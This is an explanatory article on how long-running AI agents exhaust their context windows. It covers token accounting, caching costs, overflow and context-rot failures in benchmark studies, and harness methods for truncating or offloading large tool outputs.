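# Context-window exhaustion in long-running AI agents, and planning around limited context

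## What uses up an AI agent's context window?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and looking at each result before choosing the next action. The model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take into account at one time, and everything the agent has read and written so far on the task counts against it. A short task leaves most of the window empty, but a bug hunt through a large codebase can run to hundreds of steps and fill it. Context exhaustion occurs when the next step no longer fits. The run may then fail, and agents often begin to make more mistakes well before that point.

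Developers can save room by having the software around the model show it less of each result, delete old results, replace the history with a summary, or hand part of the work to a second model with its own context window. Each method loses information or uses extra resources. Getting an agent to predict how much room a task will need and plan around it is harder, and remains largely unsolved.

### The agent loop

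Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates a token with about four characters, so 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The AI company Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens are about 500 pages of text.

A model on its own only turns input text into output text, so it cannot open a file. A separate program, the harness, runs the tools and decides what goes into each request to the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the runtime environment that holds together an agent's memory, skills and connections to other software. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains these steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

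The harness first sends the model a request that holds standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of every tool the model may call, some facts about the machine, and the user's task. The model replies either with a final answer or with a tool call, say a command to print a file. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds both the call and the tool output to the end of the previous request, and sends everything again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. One reply together with the results of its tool calls makes a turn, and the full record of turns is the agent's trajectory. (Bolin uses "turn" for the longer stretch from a user's message to the final answer.)

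The model keeps nothing between requests, so each request has to supply everything the model should take into account. OpenAI's API lets a harness refer to an earlier response instead of resending the text, but this only reduces network traffic, since the history still takes up just as much of the context window. Codex doesn't use this option, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to support customers who don't allow OpenAI to store their data.

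Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that context fills up because the model decides what happens next, so it needs the whole record each time to work out where it is in the task. They would rather have ordinary code run the loop and call the model only for steps that need judgment, though they grant that this may not be possible for open-ended work with no known structure. Most agents in use today run the loop as Bolin describes it.

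### What has to fit

The accounting is simple as long as the harness removes nothing. Let $F$ be the fixed part, meaning the instructions and tool descriptions. In turn $i$ the model writes $m_i$ tokens and gets back $o_i$ tokens of tool output. After $t$ turns the context, that is, the tokens actually in the window, comes to

$$C_t = F + \sum_{i=1}^{t} (m_i + o_i).$$

*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) uses much the same sum for agents that search the web, and notes that the $o_i$ can come to dominate it because searches return long lists of results and excerpts.

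The context cannot grow all the way to the edge of the window, because the model also needs somewhere to write its next reply. Definitions differ slightly here. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats the window as a limit on input alone, while Bolin counts input and output together. OpenAI's published limits follow the second usage: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and the remaining 128,000 are exactly the longest reply the model can write. With $R$ for the reserve and $W$ for the window, the agent can carry on only while

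$$C_t + R \le W.$$

If an agent has a 200,000-token window, with a fixed part of 15,000 tokens and a reserve of 20,000, it has 165,000 tokens left for history. At 3,000 tokens per turn, that is enough for 55 turns. The context then stands at 180,000 tokens, leaving room for one closing reply but not for another round of tool use.

If the agent begins by printing a 90,000-token log file, the room for history drops to 75,000 tokens, and the agent gets 25 turns instead of 55. Even if it needed only four lines of the log, the other lines stay in every later request because the basic loop never removes them.

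The fixed part is easy to overlook because users never see most of it. According to *Context Compaction Theory*, the system prompt that Codex uses for GPT-5 is several hundred lines long, and each tool that users connect adds its own description. Providers also insert text, such as safety instructions, after the request leaves the user's machine, so the harness can't count all of the tokens itself. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) therefore budgets from the token count that the provider returned for the previous request.

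### How large current windows are

Several older Claude models from Anthropic, including Opus 4.1, have the 200,000-token window used in the example. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of 1 million tokens for the current Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with replies of up to 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's two latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with the same reply limit.

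Google allows much longer replies. Its *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's most capable model, as able to generate up to 1 million tokens. In the sister model Gemini 4 Argon, at least, input, thinking and output all share a single window of 1,048,576 tokens, according to 杨 (2026) in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a Chinese news report on the launch. The developer therefore has to choose the reserve $R$, and a larger reserve leaves less room for the history.

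With GPT-6 Astra's 922,000 input tokens, the agent in the example would last about 300 turns. That is enough for many tasks, but the larger window helps less than its size suggests, partly because models become less reliable as the context grows and partly because of price. Once a request to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges twice the usual rate for all of its input and 1.5 times the usual rate for its output.

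### Reading the same text again

Since every request contains the whole history, the model processes the early parts of a task over and over. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) defines the input cost of a trajectory accordingly, as the sum of the context over all requests. If every turn adds the same number of tokens $a$, the total over $n$ turns is

$$nF + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. Over the example's 55 turns, the agent reads about 5.3 million tokens in total, though its context never exceeds 180,000. The 300-turn version in the larger window would read about 141 million, nearly 27 times as much for five and a half times as many turns. The agent with the big log reads about 3.5 million tokens over its 25 turns, and 2.25 million of those come from reading the same log file 25 times.

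Providers reduce this with prompt caching. When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token, which the provider can store. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider loads the stored values and computes only the new part. This suits the agent loop, because each request is the previous one with something added at the end. But Bolin lists changes that prevent a match in Codex, such as switching models or altering the set of tools partway through, and mentions an early bug in which the harness lost the cache because it listed the same tools in a varying order. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), which documents another coding agent, shows the same effect when a summary replaces old history. The provider has to recompute everything after the first changed token, even recent messages that are unchanged.

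Caching makes input much cheaper. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens of ordinary input, $10 per million written to the cache and $0.40 per million read from it. The input of the 55-turn example would cost about $42 without caching and about $3.80 with every request hitting the cache. Anthropic's discount is larger, with $8 for fresh input and $0.20 for cache reads, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

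Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of running the model linear rather than quadratic. This is only roughly true of the bill. The provider still charges for every cached token on every request, so the quadratic term remains, at a twentieth of the price. In the example, cache reads of the history and the fixed part together come to about $2 of the $3.80. Caching doesn't remove all the computation either, because the model still has to read the stored values of all earlier tokens for each token it generates. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a typical request with about 153,000 cached tokens, reading the cache takes 3.7 watt-hours and processing the same tokens afresh would add another 9.3. Nobody has checked the paper's energy model against measurements at such lengths, so the figures are a rough guide.

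Caching does not free any room in the context window. According to *FlowPlan* (2026), caching can lower the cost of repeated text but leaves the number of tokens unchanged. A cached log of 90,000 tokens still fills 90,000 tokens of the window, so an agent with perfect caching runs out of room at the same turn as an agent with none.

### Two kinds of budget

"Token budget" can mean either a context budget, which limits how many tokens may be in the context at one time, or a spending budget, which limits the total tokens, money or tool calls used over the whole task.

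The harness can free up room in the context by removing something. If it deletes 90,000 tokens of old tool output after turn 55, the agent in the example can continue for another 30 turns, but the 5.3 million tokens the model has already processed are still billed. Whether a task fits in the window depends on its peak context, the largest context that any single request has to hold, while its cost depends on the total tokens across all requests.

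Either limit can be the first to stop a run. With a spending budget of 2 million input tokens, the same agent has to stop after 32 turns, when its context holds 111,000 tokens and 69,000 are still free. Methods that help an agent stay within one limit can make it reach the other sooner. Deleting old text frees room but invalidates the cache, so the next request may cost more than if the text had been left in. Similarly, an agent that reads a large file in twenty pieces, dropping each piece after use, keeps its peak context low but pays for twenty requests.

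### What fills the windows of real agents

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, four times each. Their harness carried the full history forward unchanged. On average a task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a one-step reasoning problem about code, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Input accounts for most of the gap. (They call its growth exponential. With turns of steady size it is quadratic, which is bad enough.)

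They then divided the work of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, into five phases, from setting up to closing out. Cache reads were the largest category in every phase, both in tokens and in dollars, even though they have the lowest price per token. In one trajectory that they followed request by request, the cost of re-reading rose slowly and evenly. Costs spiked when the agent added new text by opening files, running tests, and writing scripts or the final summary.

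Ordinary use looks even more lopsided. Vartziotis and colleagues traced one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over ten weeks in the summer of 2026. The work covered 42 sessions and nearly a billion tokens.

| Kind of token | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Read from the cache | 94.75% |
| Written to the cache | 4.87% |
| Model output | 0.36% |
| Other input | 0.02% |

The model read about 260 tokens from the cache for every token it wrote. The average cached context rose from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last, but it grew only 1.4-fold within any one task. Most of what filled the window was therefore left over from earlier tasks in the same session, some of which may have had little to do with the current one. Nearly half of the tasks involved no tool calls, but the model still reread the accumulated history for them. The data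 come from one person's work and leave out small projects, so the exact shares will not apply to everyone. The overall pattern agrees with the benchmark runs of Bai and colleagues.

Totals of this kind are a better measure of spending than of how full the window is. They count a token from the first turn dozens of times and a token from the last turn once, though each takes up the same space in the window. New text is a better guide to what the window contains. In the Claude Code trace, the model wrote 3.6 million tokens while 48.3 million went into the cache, so the model's output would be around 7% of what entered. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because cached text expires and is counted again when the provider rewrites it. Most of the rest must come from instructions, user messages and, especially in agents that read files and run tests, tool output.

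Most of the model's own output is tool calls and thinking rather than messages to the user. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) splits the output of several open models into these three categories. In versions without a thinking mode, tool calls made up 70% to 98% of the output. A tool call can be long because an agent that creates a file has to write out the whole file in the call. In versions with a thinking mode, thinking made up 46% to 68% of the output for Gemma and 29% to 41% for Qwen. Thinking can also stay in the window. Codex, for example, includes the model's encrypted reasoning in the next request, along with the tool call that followed from it.

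Input can make up a smaller share of tokens in designs with several agents. *Tokenomics* (2026) measured ChatDev, in which several models in different roles develop software by exchanging messages, and found that 53.9% of tokens were input, 24.4% output and 21.6% reasoning. In the Claude Code trace, 99% were input. A likely reason for the difference is that agents that mainly discuss and review code take in less text from tools and re-read shorter histories.

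How an agent works also affects how much context it uses. In runs by Bai and colleagues, about half of the file actions of models that used more tokens, such as Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, were repeat views or edits of the same file. Viewing a file again adds a second copy to the context and leaves the first in place. On identical tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. When one model ran the same task four times, the run with the most tokens typically used twice as many as the run with the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Human experts' ratings of a task's difficulty only weakly predicted its token use, and the models' own predictions were little better.

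## What goes wrong as the window fills?

When a request is too long for the window, the provider refuses it. The run may then crash, end without a result, or continue for many turns without getting any work done. Agents also make more mistakes as the window fills, even while there is still plenty of room. This decline is harder to notice than a refused request and much harder to explain.

### When the next request does not fit

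In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) built an agent that designs digital circuits in Verilog, a hardware description language. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to write a pseudorandom number generator. The agent wrote the circuit, fixed an incompatibility with the compiler and got a clean compile. It then ran a simulation that printed a line for every clock cycle. The harness put all of that output into the next request, and Google's API rejected the request for exceeding 1,048,576 tokens. The run crashed, although the circuit had looked reasonable until then.

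The command must have printed far more than the hundreds of lines that Yubeaton and colleagues describe. Each line holds a cycle number and a four-digit hexadecimal value, which is perhaps 15 tokens, so it takes about 70,000 lines to fill the window. Four hexadecimal digits allow 65,536 values. If the simulation stepped through all of them, which is a guess, that one command printed nearly a million tokens.

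A harness can also overfill the window by loading too much at the start. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) asked coding agents to change large C and C++ projects and checked whether the new code was correct and secure. On a task in the HarfBuzz project, the Aider harness first worked out the structure of the repository, then loaded 13 relevant files at once. That exceeded Claude Sonnet 4.5's 200,000-token window, and the run ended without a patch. Two other harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, solved the same task with the same model by opening a few files at a time and running commands in between. The benchmark's reference solutions change 1.9 files on average, so the agent probably didn't need most of the 13.

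*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower collapse in a model trained to work in a Linux terminal. One test task was to download and build version 2.2 of the graphics program POV-Ray, but the usual download site no longer had the archive. An early version of the model, not yet trained with reinforcement learning (trial and error), kept retrying, and each attempt added a full web page to the context instead of the file. Each request could hold only 56,000 tokens, and the context exceeded that limit 51 times. In 50 of those cases the harness's fallback also failed, and the harness recorded a stock message about technical difficulties in place of the model's reply. The agent had worked normally for 50 turns, but the remaining 50 were lost to these failures.

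According to Yang and colleagues, a larger context window would not have made this run succeed. In its closing report, the model correctly stated that it had downloaded a web page and should look for another source, but it never found one. After reinforcement learning, the model made the same diagnosis, switched to a working mirror and finished in 65 turns with no overruns. It issued 86 commands, about as many as the earlier version's 92. The window filled up because the agent stuck to a plan that couldn't work, and after the overflow it could no longer change course.

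Few studies count overflow separately, so it is hard to say how often such failures happen. In the Verilog runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro crashed 9.1% of the time with basic instructions and 1.7% of the time with instructions that prescribed a fixed order of steps. The other three models that Yubeaton and colleagues analysed crashed in 27% to 39% of runs with basic instructions. These figures include crashes of every kind, so they are only an upper limit for overflow. In SecureVibeBench, roughly 15% of the incorrect attempts by SWE-agent and OpenHands produced no output, for any reason. The share was much higher for Aider, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to loading too many files at once. All three harnesses ran the same models, so the choice of harness evidently matters a great deal.

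### Looping after an overflow

Many harnesses avoid the crash by compressing the history when the window is nearly full, but the agent may then forget what it has already tried. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer. An agent with a window of about 41,000 tokens had to write a winning warrior. The harness compressed the history at step 21, and at step 22 the agent noted that its warrior was doing badly against one opponent and wrote a new one called Omni. The harness compressed the history again at step 23. At step 24 the agent announced a new strategy but wrote exactly the same program, which it named Omni 2. The run eventually timed out.

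In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) describe a failure they call context-overflow looping, in which an agent that has reached its context limit proposes a "new" approach that is logically identical to one that has already failed. They used GPT-5 to look for this pattern in failed runs of terminal agents and found it in at most 2.8% of failures under their main harness. That harness never compresses the history, so an agent has few occasions to forget what it has tried, and the figure can't be applied to harnesses that do compress.

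Agents also repeat themselves for reasons other than forgetting. Using the same harness, Suvarna and colleagues found that repeating a step when nothing had changed was among the most frequent failures for every model they tested, so some agents that loop after an overflow would probably have looped anyway. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that lost history matters. In one of their training runs, a faulty setting made nearly all summaries fail. Agents redid finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

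### Context rot

Context rot is the decline in a model's reliability as its context grows, before the window is full. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) is designed to measure it in agents by giving them the same task in environments of different sizes.

The researchers adapted 15 tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. Most resemble office work, such as compiling an exam timetable from a course website and a mailbox, or finding low-stock products in an online shop. The agents work through tools that imitate real services, including Google Calendar, the course platform Canvas and the database service BigQuery. The tools use local databases, which a program can fill with as many courses, emails or products as the researchers want. The agent's instructions stay the same however much data there is.

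Zeng and colleagues measure an environment's size with a script that calls the tools, gathers all the output an agent would need to read, and counts its tokens. They use seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each task has five randomly generated versions at each size, for 75 samples per size and 525 in total. A program marks each sample pass or fail by comparing the final state of the environment with the correct one.

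The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed. The scores date from February 2026, and GPT-5.2 ran at its medium reasoning setting.

| Model | Window | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
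| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 62.7 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

With 75 samples per cell, differences of a few points mean little, but the overall decline is far too large to be chance.

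Some of the decline is ordinary overflow, though. When a context outgrew the model's window, the harness kept only the most recent part. Claude's trajectories averaged 433,000 tokens at the 128K setting and 1.8 million at 256K, so the agent must have spent much of its time fetching data that it had already seen and lost. Its scores at those two settings therefore can't be attributed to context rot alone. But at 96K the average trajectory was 173,000 tokens, which still fits in the window, and the score had already dropped from 96.0% to 45.3%. GPT-5.2 gives clearer evidence of context rot, because its trajectories never averaged more than 158,000 tokens in a window of 400,000, and its score still fell from 72.0% to 21.3%.

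### How agents fail in the larger environments

Zeng and colleagues read the trajectories and describe four patterns that were rare in small environments. They give an example of each but don't count how often it occurred.

Stopping the search too early is the pattern with the most quantitative evidence. In one task, the agent had to list all products that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200 products. It fetched only the first page of 100, found no match, concluded that the shop had none and left the output file empty.

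Tool use across the whole benchmark is consistent with this. The environment grows 32-fold from the smallest setting to the largest, but GPT-5.2's tool calls per task rose only from 24 to 42, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 21 to 34. At 8K, GPT-5.2 took in 1.3 times as much tool output as the script had gathered, but at 256K it took in only about half as much as the script. MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7 even read less in total at 256K than at 128K. Models that took in more text tended to score higher, so much of the unread material seems to have been needed, although reading less can be sensible, as when an agent has a database add up a column and return only the sum.

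In other runs, the agent could access the information it needed but failed to combine it. To build the exam timetable, it had to collect exam dates from Canvas announcements and emails, then use the Canvas dashboard to match each exam to its course. It used the announcements but ignored the exams in the emails and never opened the dashboard, so the timetable was incomplete.

Agents also lost track of explicit instructions. In one task, the agent was told to put the results of a website experiment in an existing file without changing the column names. It wrote "A_conversion_pct" where the file had "A_conversion %", and failed. Zeng and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent not inspecting the file, but the trajectory they print includes a command to open it. If that command worked, the agent had seen the right name and still changed it.

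In the last pattern, the agent distorts facts that it had retrieved correctly. In one case, a query returned a vibration reading of 1.61 for a factory machine, but the agent entered 2.46 when it later wrote a script to process the data. The machine's normal range ends at 2.0, so the anomaly report included a healthy machine.

### Is length itself to blame?

Zeng and colleagues keep the instructions fixed to isolate the effect of context length, but a larger environment also has more products, exams and sensor readings, each of which is another opportunity for a mistake. In the shop, stopping after the first page would have been correct if there were fewer than 100 products. The agent could therefore behave the same way in both shops and fail only in the larger one, without any loss of ability.

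A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent handles each 8K portion of an environment correctly with the same probability $p$, no matter how long its context is, and has to get every portion right. Its chance of success in an environment $k$ times as large is then $p^k$. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96.0% at 8K, so take $p = 0.96$:

| Setting | $k$ | Predicted from the number of items alone | Actual score |
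|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 4 | 85% | 84.0% |
| 64K | 8 | 72% | 65.3% |
| 128K | 16 | 52% | 34.0% |
| 256K | 32 | 27% | 14.7% |

On these assumptions, the extra items alone would account for most of the decline, and truncation could explain part of the remaining gap at the two largest sizes. But the same formula predicts a score of 7% for GPT-5.2 at 64K, where it scored 52.0%. Perhaps most of GPT-5.2's failures at 8K came from a few tasks that it couldn't do at any size, or perhaps it used scripts for which the number of items hardly matters. The formula therefore doesn't describe well how agents work in general, but it does show that a curve like Claude's can arise without context rot.

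A clean test would hold the work constant and vary only how much other text is in the window. Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *When Agents Go Quiet*. They began with an incident in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was supposed to turn about 90,000 tokens of notes in its 200,000-token window into a formatted Word document. It returned five empty replies in a row. They then asked three models to write documents of increasing length with the window filled to different levels, and recorded whether each reply was complete, cut off or empty.

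They summarise the results as the number of tokens that a model can reliably write in one reply. With a window of $C$ tokens, of which $o$ are occupied, this is

$$\alpha\!\left(\frac{o}{C}\right)\,(C - o),$$

where $\alpha$ falls from 1 for an empty window to 0 for a full one. If only the lack of space mattered, $\alpha$ would stay at 1 until the end. They found that it dropped below one half when the window was only about 55% full.

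This is weak evidence for context rot in current agents, where a fuller window makes a model worse at the same job. The formula doesn't explain the incident it was meant to explain. Agyemang and colleagues put $\alpha$ for Claude at about 0.77 when the window is 45% full, which would leave room for some 85,000 tokens, but the document needed only about 10,000. When they repeated the task at 45% full, writing the whole document in one reply still failed in 14 of 15 attempts across the three models. A cap on the length of a single reply, which they mention as a possible factor, would explain this better, and such a cap applies however empty the window is. The repeat tests didn't include a nearly empty window for comparison, and all three models date from 2024.

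In LOCA-bench, Zeng and colleagues let four models process tool results in code, which kept much of the text out of the window, and all four did better. But code also goes through every item without losing count, so this result doesn't separate the two explanations either.

There are still good reasons to expect that length does some harm of its own. One lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one relevant token scores $s$ points higher than $N$ irrelevant ones, its weight is

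$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + N}.$$

With $s = 10$, the relevant token gets 73% of the weight among 8,000 others, but only 8% among 256,000. A model can compensate by giving relevant text a higher score, and it combines the results of many attention operations, so the formula doesn't predict how much accuracy will fall. But the model does have to distinguish relevant text from the rest more sharply as the context grows.

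Training is probably another factor. Short texts are much more common than very long ones, so models are trained less on using information from hundreds of thousands of tokens back. Long contexts also tend to contain more material that resembles the information the model needs. Sensor readings look much alike, for example, and the wrong vibration value in the factory task could have come from confusing one reading with another. Zeng and colleagues can also deliberately add distracting announcements and emails to their environments. LOCA-bench records only what agents do, so its results can't be used to distinguish between these causes.

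The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the length of the context causes the failures, removing old text should help even when the amount of work stays the same. If the agent has too many items to get through, it needs a reliable way of going through all of them, such as a script, because a tidier context won't make it check the second page of products. Most real tasks probably involve both problems.

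### Would a larger window help?

A larger window helps with overflow. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest window in LOCA-bench, at 130,000 tokens, and its average trajectory reached that length at the 64K setting. At the next setting up, its score fell from 45.3% to 16.0%, the steepest drop between neighbouring settings for any model. GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking also lost about half their scores at that step, although their average trajectories didn't fill their windows, so overflow was probably only part of the reason for DeepSeek-V3.2's drop.

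However, an agent can be inaccurate even when most of its window is empty. Gemini 3 Flash, which had a window of about a million tokens, scored only 21.3% at the 128K setting. Its trajectories there averaged 101,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the window. At 256K, it scored 17.3% and its trajectories averaged 142,000 tokens. The typical run at that setting left more than 85% of the window empty, and the agent had taken in only about half as much text as the script had.

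Gemini 3 Flash is a smaller, faster model that scored only 64.0% in the easiest setting, so its low scores partly reflect its general ability. It is fairer to compare how much of its initial score each model kept, and by that measure a larger window evidently didn't bring a slower decline. At 128K, Gemini kept 33% of its 8K score, Claude Opus 4.5 kept 35% with a window a fifth of the size, and GPT-5.2 kept 54% with a window between the two.

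Even when the problem is overflow, a larger window may only postpone it. The Verilog agent used up a million tokens partway through a fairly small task because nothing limited how much the simulation could print. An agent that adds a web page to its context with every failed download will fill any window if it is allowed enough turns. A million-token window would have held nearly 18 times as much as the one in the POV-Ray run, but the agent still couldn't have downloaded the file from that server, because it wasn't there.

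The LOCA-bench scores date from February 2026, and the three proprietary models came out in November and December 2025. Current models are much more capable and may well stay reliable at lengths where those models had already failed, but how far the decline has moved can't be inferred from these scores. In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues tested GLM-5.2, a successor to the GLM-4.7 in the table, with about a quarter of its million-token window available. Repeated steps, ignored instructions and weak checking were still among its most frequent failures, though it had fewer of them than the small models in the same study. The study doesn't break the failures down by context length, so it's unclear whether long contexts caused them.

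## What should a tool return when its output is too large?

The Verilog run crashed because the harness passed everything the simulation printed to the model. A harness can prevent this by limiting how much of each tool output the model sees. Output truncation cuts the output to a set size and discards the rest. Offloading saves the full output to a file and gives the model only a preview and the file's location.

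Agents probably don't need most of what a harness would hold back. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts a line of tool output as used if the agent later refers to a value in it, such as a path or a number. By that measure, agents used 27% of the tokens in their tool outputs and used nothing from 36% of the outputs. The measure misses lines that affect what the agent does but that it never refers to, such as a list of passing tests that leads it to move on, so the share of tokens used is likely higher. But the harness has to cut the output before anyone knows which lines the agent will need.

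### Which part to keep

The simplest truncation rules keep the beginning of the output (the head), the end (the tail), or some of both. How well they work depends on where the important lines tend to be.

A build log usually starts with compiler settings and ends with the build's result, so an agent that sees only the start may not learn that the build failed. The end shows the failure but not always its cause. When several files compile in parallel, other jobs can keep printing long after the first error, and the last lines may contain only a general failure message. Keeping both the start and the end still loses an error in the middle.

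For a long test report, the end is usually more useful than the beginning, because many test programs finish with the number and names of the failed tests, while the beginning may show only passing tests. But the explanation of each failure comes earlier, so an agent that sees only the end may know which tests failed but not why.

Whether a tool can safely drop the end of a long list of search results depends on how the list is ordered. A search engine puts the most relevant results first, so the last ones are hardly worth keeping. Tools that search code, such as grep, list files in directory order. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, found that in this order the file the agent needed came first in only 24% of 500 bug-fixing tasks. They then asked five models to pick the right file from lists that contained it. Sorting the lists by keyword put the right file first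 in about 70% of cases instead of 50%, but accuracy changed by less than three percentage points. Keeping the right item in the list evidently matters much more than its position.

Cutting structured data at a fixed length can remove the same information every time. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses faults from recordings of Linux kernel activity. Its harness kept only the beginning of long results, which truncated 3,827 of the 11,189 results. Every truncated result was invalid JSON because it lost its closing brackets. The fields always came in the same order, so one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. The cuts were unnecessary, since the largest request in 720 runs filled less than 6% of the context window.

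Sehgal and colleagues compared this rule with one that removes whole records and keeps every field. The agent found the culprit in 15 of 15 runs with the old rule and 14 of 15 with the new one, but with the old rule it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53 because it had to reach the answer by other routes. On a larger recording, where the evidence was in the list that the old rule deleted, the agent failed in all five runs with that rule and succeeded in three of six with whole records. There were too few runs to show how much such cuts reduce accuracy in general.

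### Telling the agent that text is missing

An agent that doesn't know a tool's output was cut may treat the part it sees as the complete result. In LOCA-bench, an agent read one page of products and concluded that the shop had no match, even though it could have asked for more. If the harness cuts output silently, even a careful agent can make this mistake, because the first hundred lines of a search look the same whether or not there were more. The harness therefore needs to insert a notice where text is missing.

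Agents don't always ask for the rest of a long output, even when it is available. Petrova and colleagues examined logs from a program that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers and splits long responses into chunks. The agents never asked for a second chunk. Logs from two other teams didn't show the same pattern, but a harness designer still can't assume that an agent will ask for the rest.

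Empty output needs a notice too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends replacing it with a sentence saying that the command finished without output, since the model may otherwise mistake the empty result for a failure.

### Saving the full output

Offloading also lets the agent retrieve the missing text. The harness runs the command and, if the output is over the threshold, writes all of it to a file. It then gives the model a preview, the output's full size, and the file's path. The agent can search the file for a word or read a range of lines, and only the results are added to the context.

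Bai, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as Files*, state the rule as a formula. Their agent searches large databases of products, papers and medical facts by running shell commands and writing its own programs. For an output $y$ and a display threshold $B$, the model sees

$$\mathrm{view}(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } |y| \le B, \\ \mathrm{head}(y) \,\Vert\, n \,\Vert\, \mathrm{tail}(y) & \text{if } |y| > B, \end{cases}$$

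where $\Vert$ joins pieces of text and $n$ is the notice. The threshold is 18,000 bytes or 1,800 lines. For anything longer, the head and the tail are each 9,000 bytes or 900 lines, whichever limit comes first. The notice gives the number of lines and bytes shown from each end, the total size, the amount left out and the path of the saved file, and suggests commands for searching it. Bai, Wang and Zhang used the rule in every version of this harness that could run shell commands, so their results don't show how much it helped.

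The terminal agent OpenDev has a lower threshold and a much shorter preview. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, it saves any output over 8,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, to a file and shows roughly the first 500 characters with the file's path. An accompanying notice suggests handing the file to a subagent if the agent can start one, or searching it piece by piece if not. The same threshold applies to reading the saved file, so the agent can't bring the whole output back by accident.

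The paper reports that typical sessions went from lasting 15–20 turns before the context overflowed to lasting 30–40. It attributes this to the 8,000-character threshold, but OpenDev had already shortened most outputs in another way. The earliest version kept every output in full, and one test run could take up 30,000 tokens. The developer then added short summaries for each kind of tool, which reduced most outputs to under 100 tokens, and only later introduced offloading for outputs that were still too long. The 15–20 turns may describe the earliest version, in which case both changes contributed to the gain. The figures come from an account of how the design evolved, not from a controlled comparison.

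It is also unclear when the summaries replaced the full text. According to the paper, a file's summary gives only the number of lines and characters, and it replaces the text before the result enters the history. But an agent can't edit a file it knows only by its length, so the model must have seen the text at some point. If the summary replaced the text afterwards, part of the gain came from deleting old results, which is a different method.

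### One log, three treatments

The 90,000-token log from the earlier example shows what each method saves. Suppose it is a build log of 9,000 lines of about 40 characters each, and the four lines that explain the failure are in the middle. The agent has room for 165,000 tokens of history, prints the log at the start of the task, and adds 3,000 tokens with every ordinary turn.

When the harness truncates output, it keeps 9,000 characters (225 lines) from each end and adds a notice of about 100 tokens. When it offloads output, it shows the same text but also saves the full output to a file. The agent then searches the file for "error", gets 20 matching lines, and reads 100 lines around the most promising one. The search and read add about 1,400 tokens, including the commands.

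| Treatment | Tokens used | Ordinary turns left | Can the agent find the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 90,000 | 25 | Yes, if it picks out four lines among 9,000 |
| Truncation | 4,600 | 53 | Only by running the build again |
| Offloading | 6,000 | 53 | Yes, with two short extra turns |

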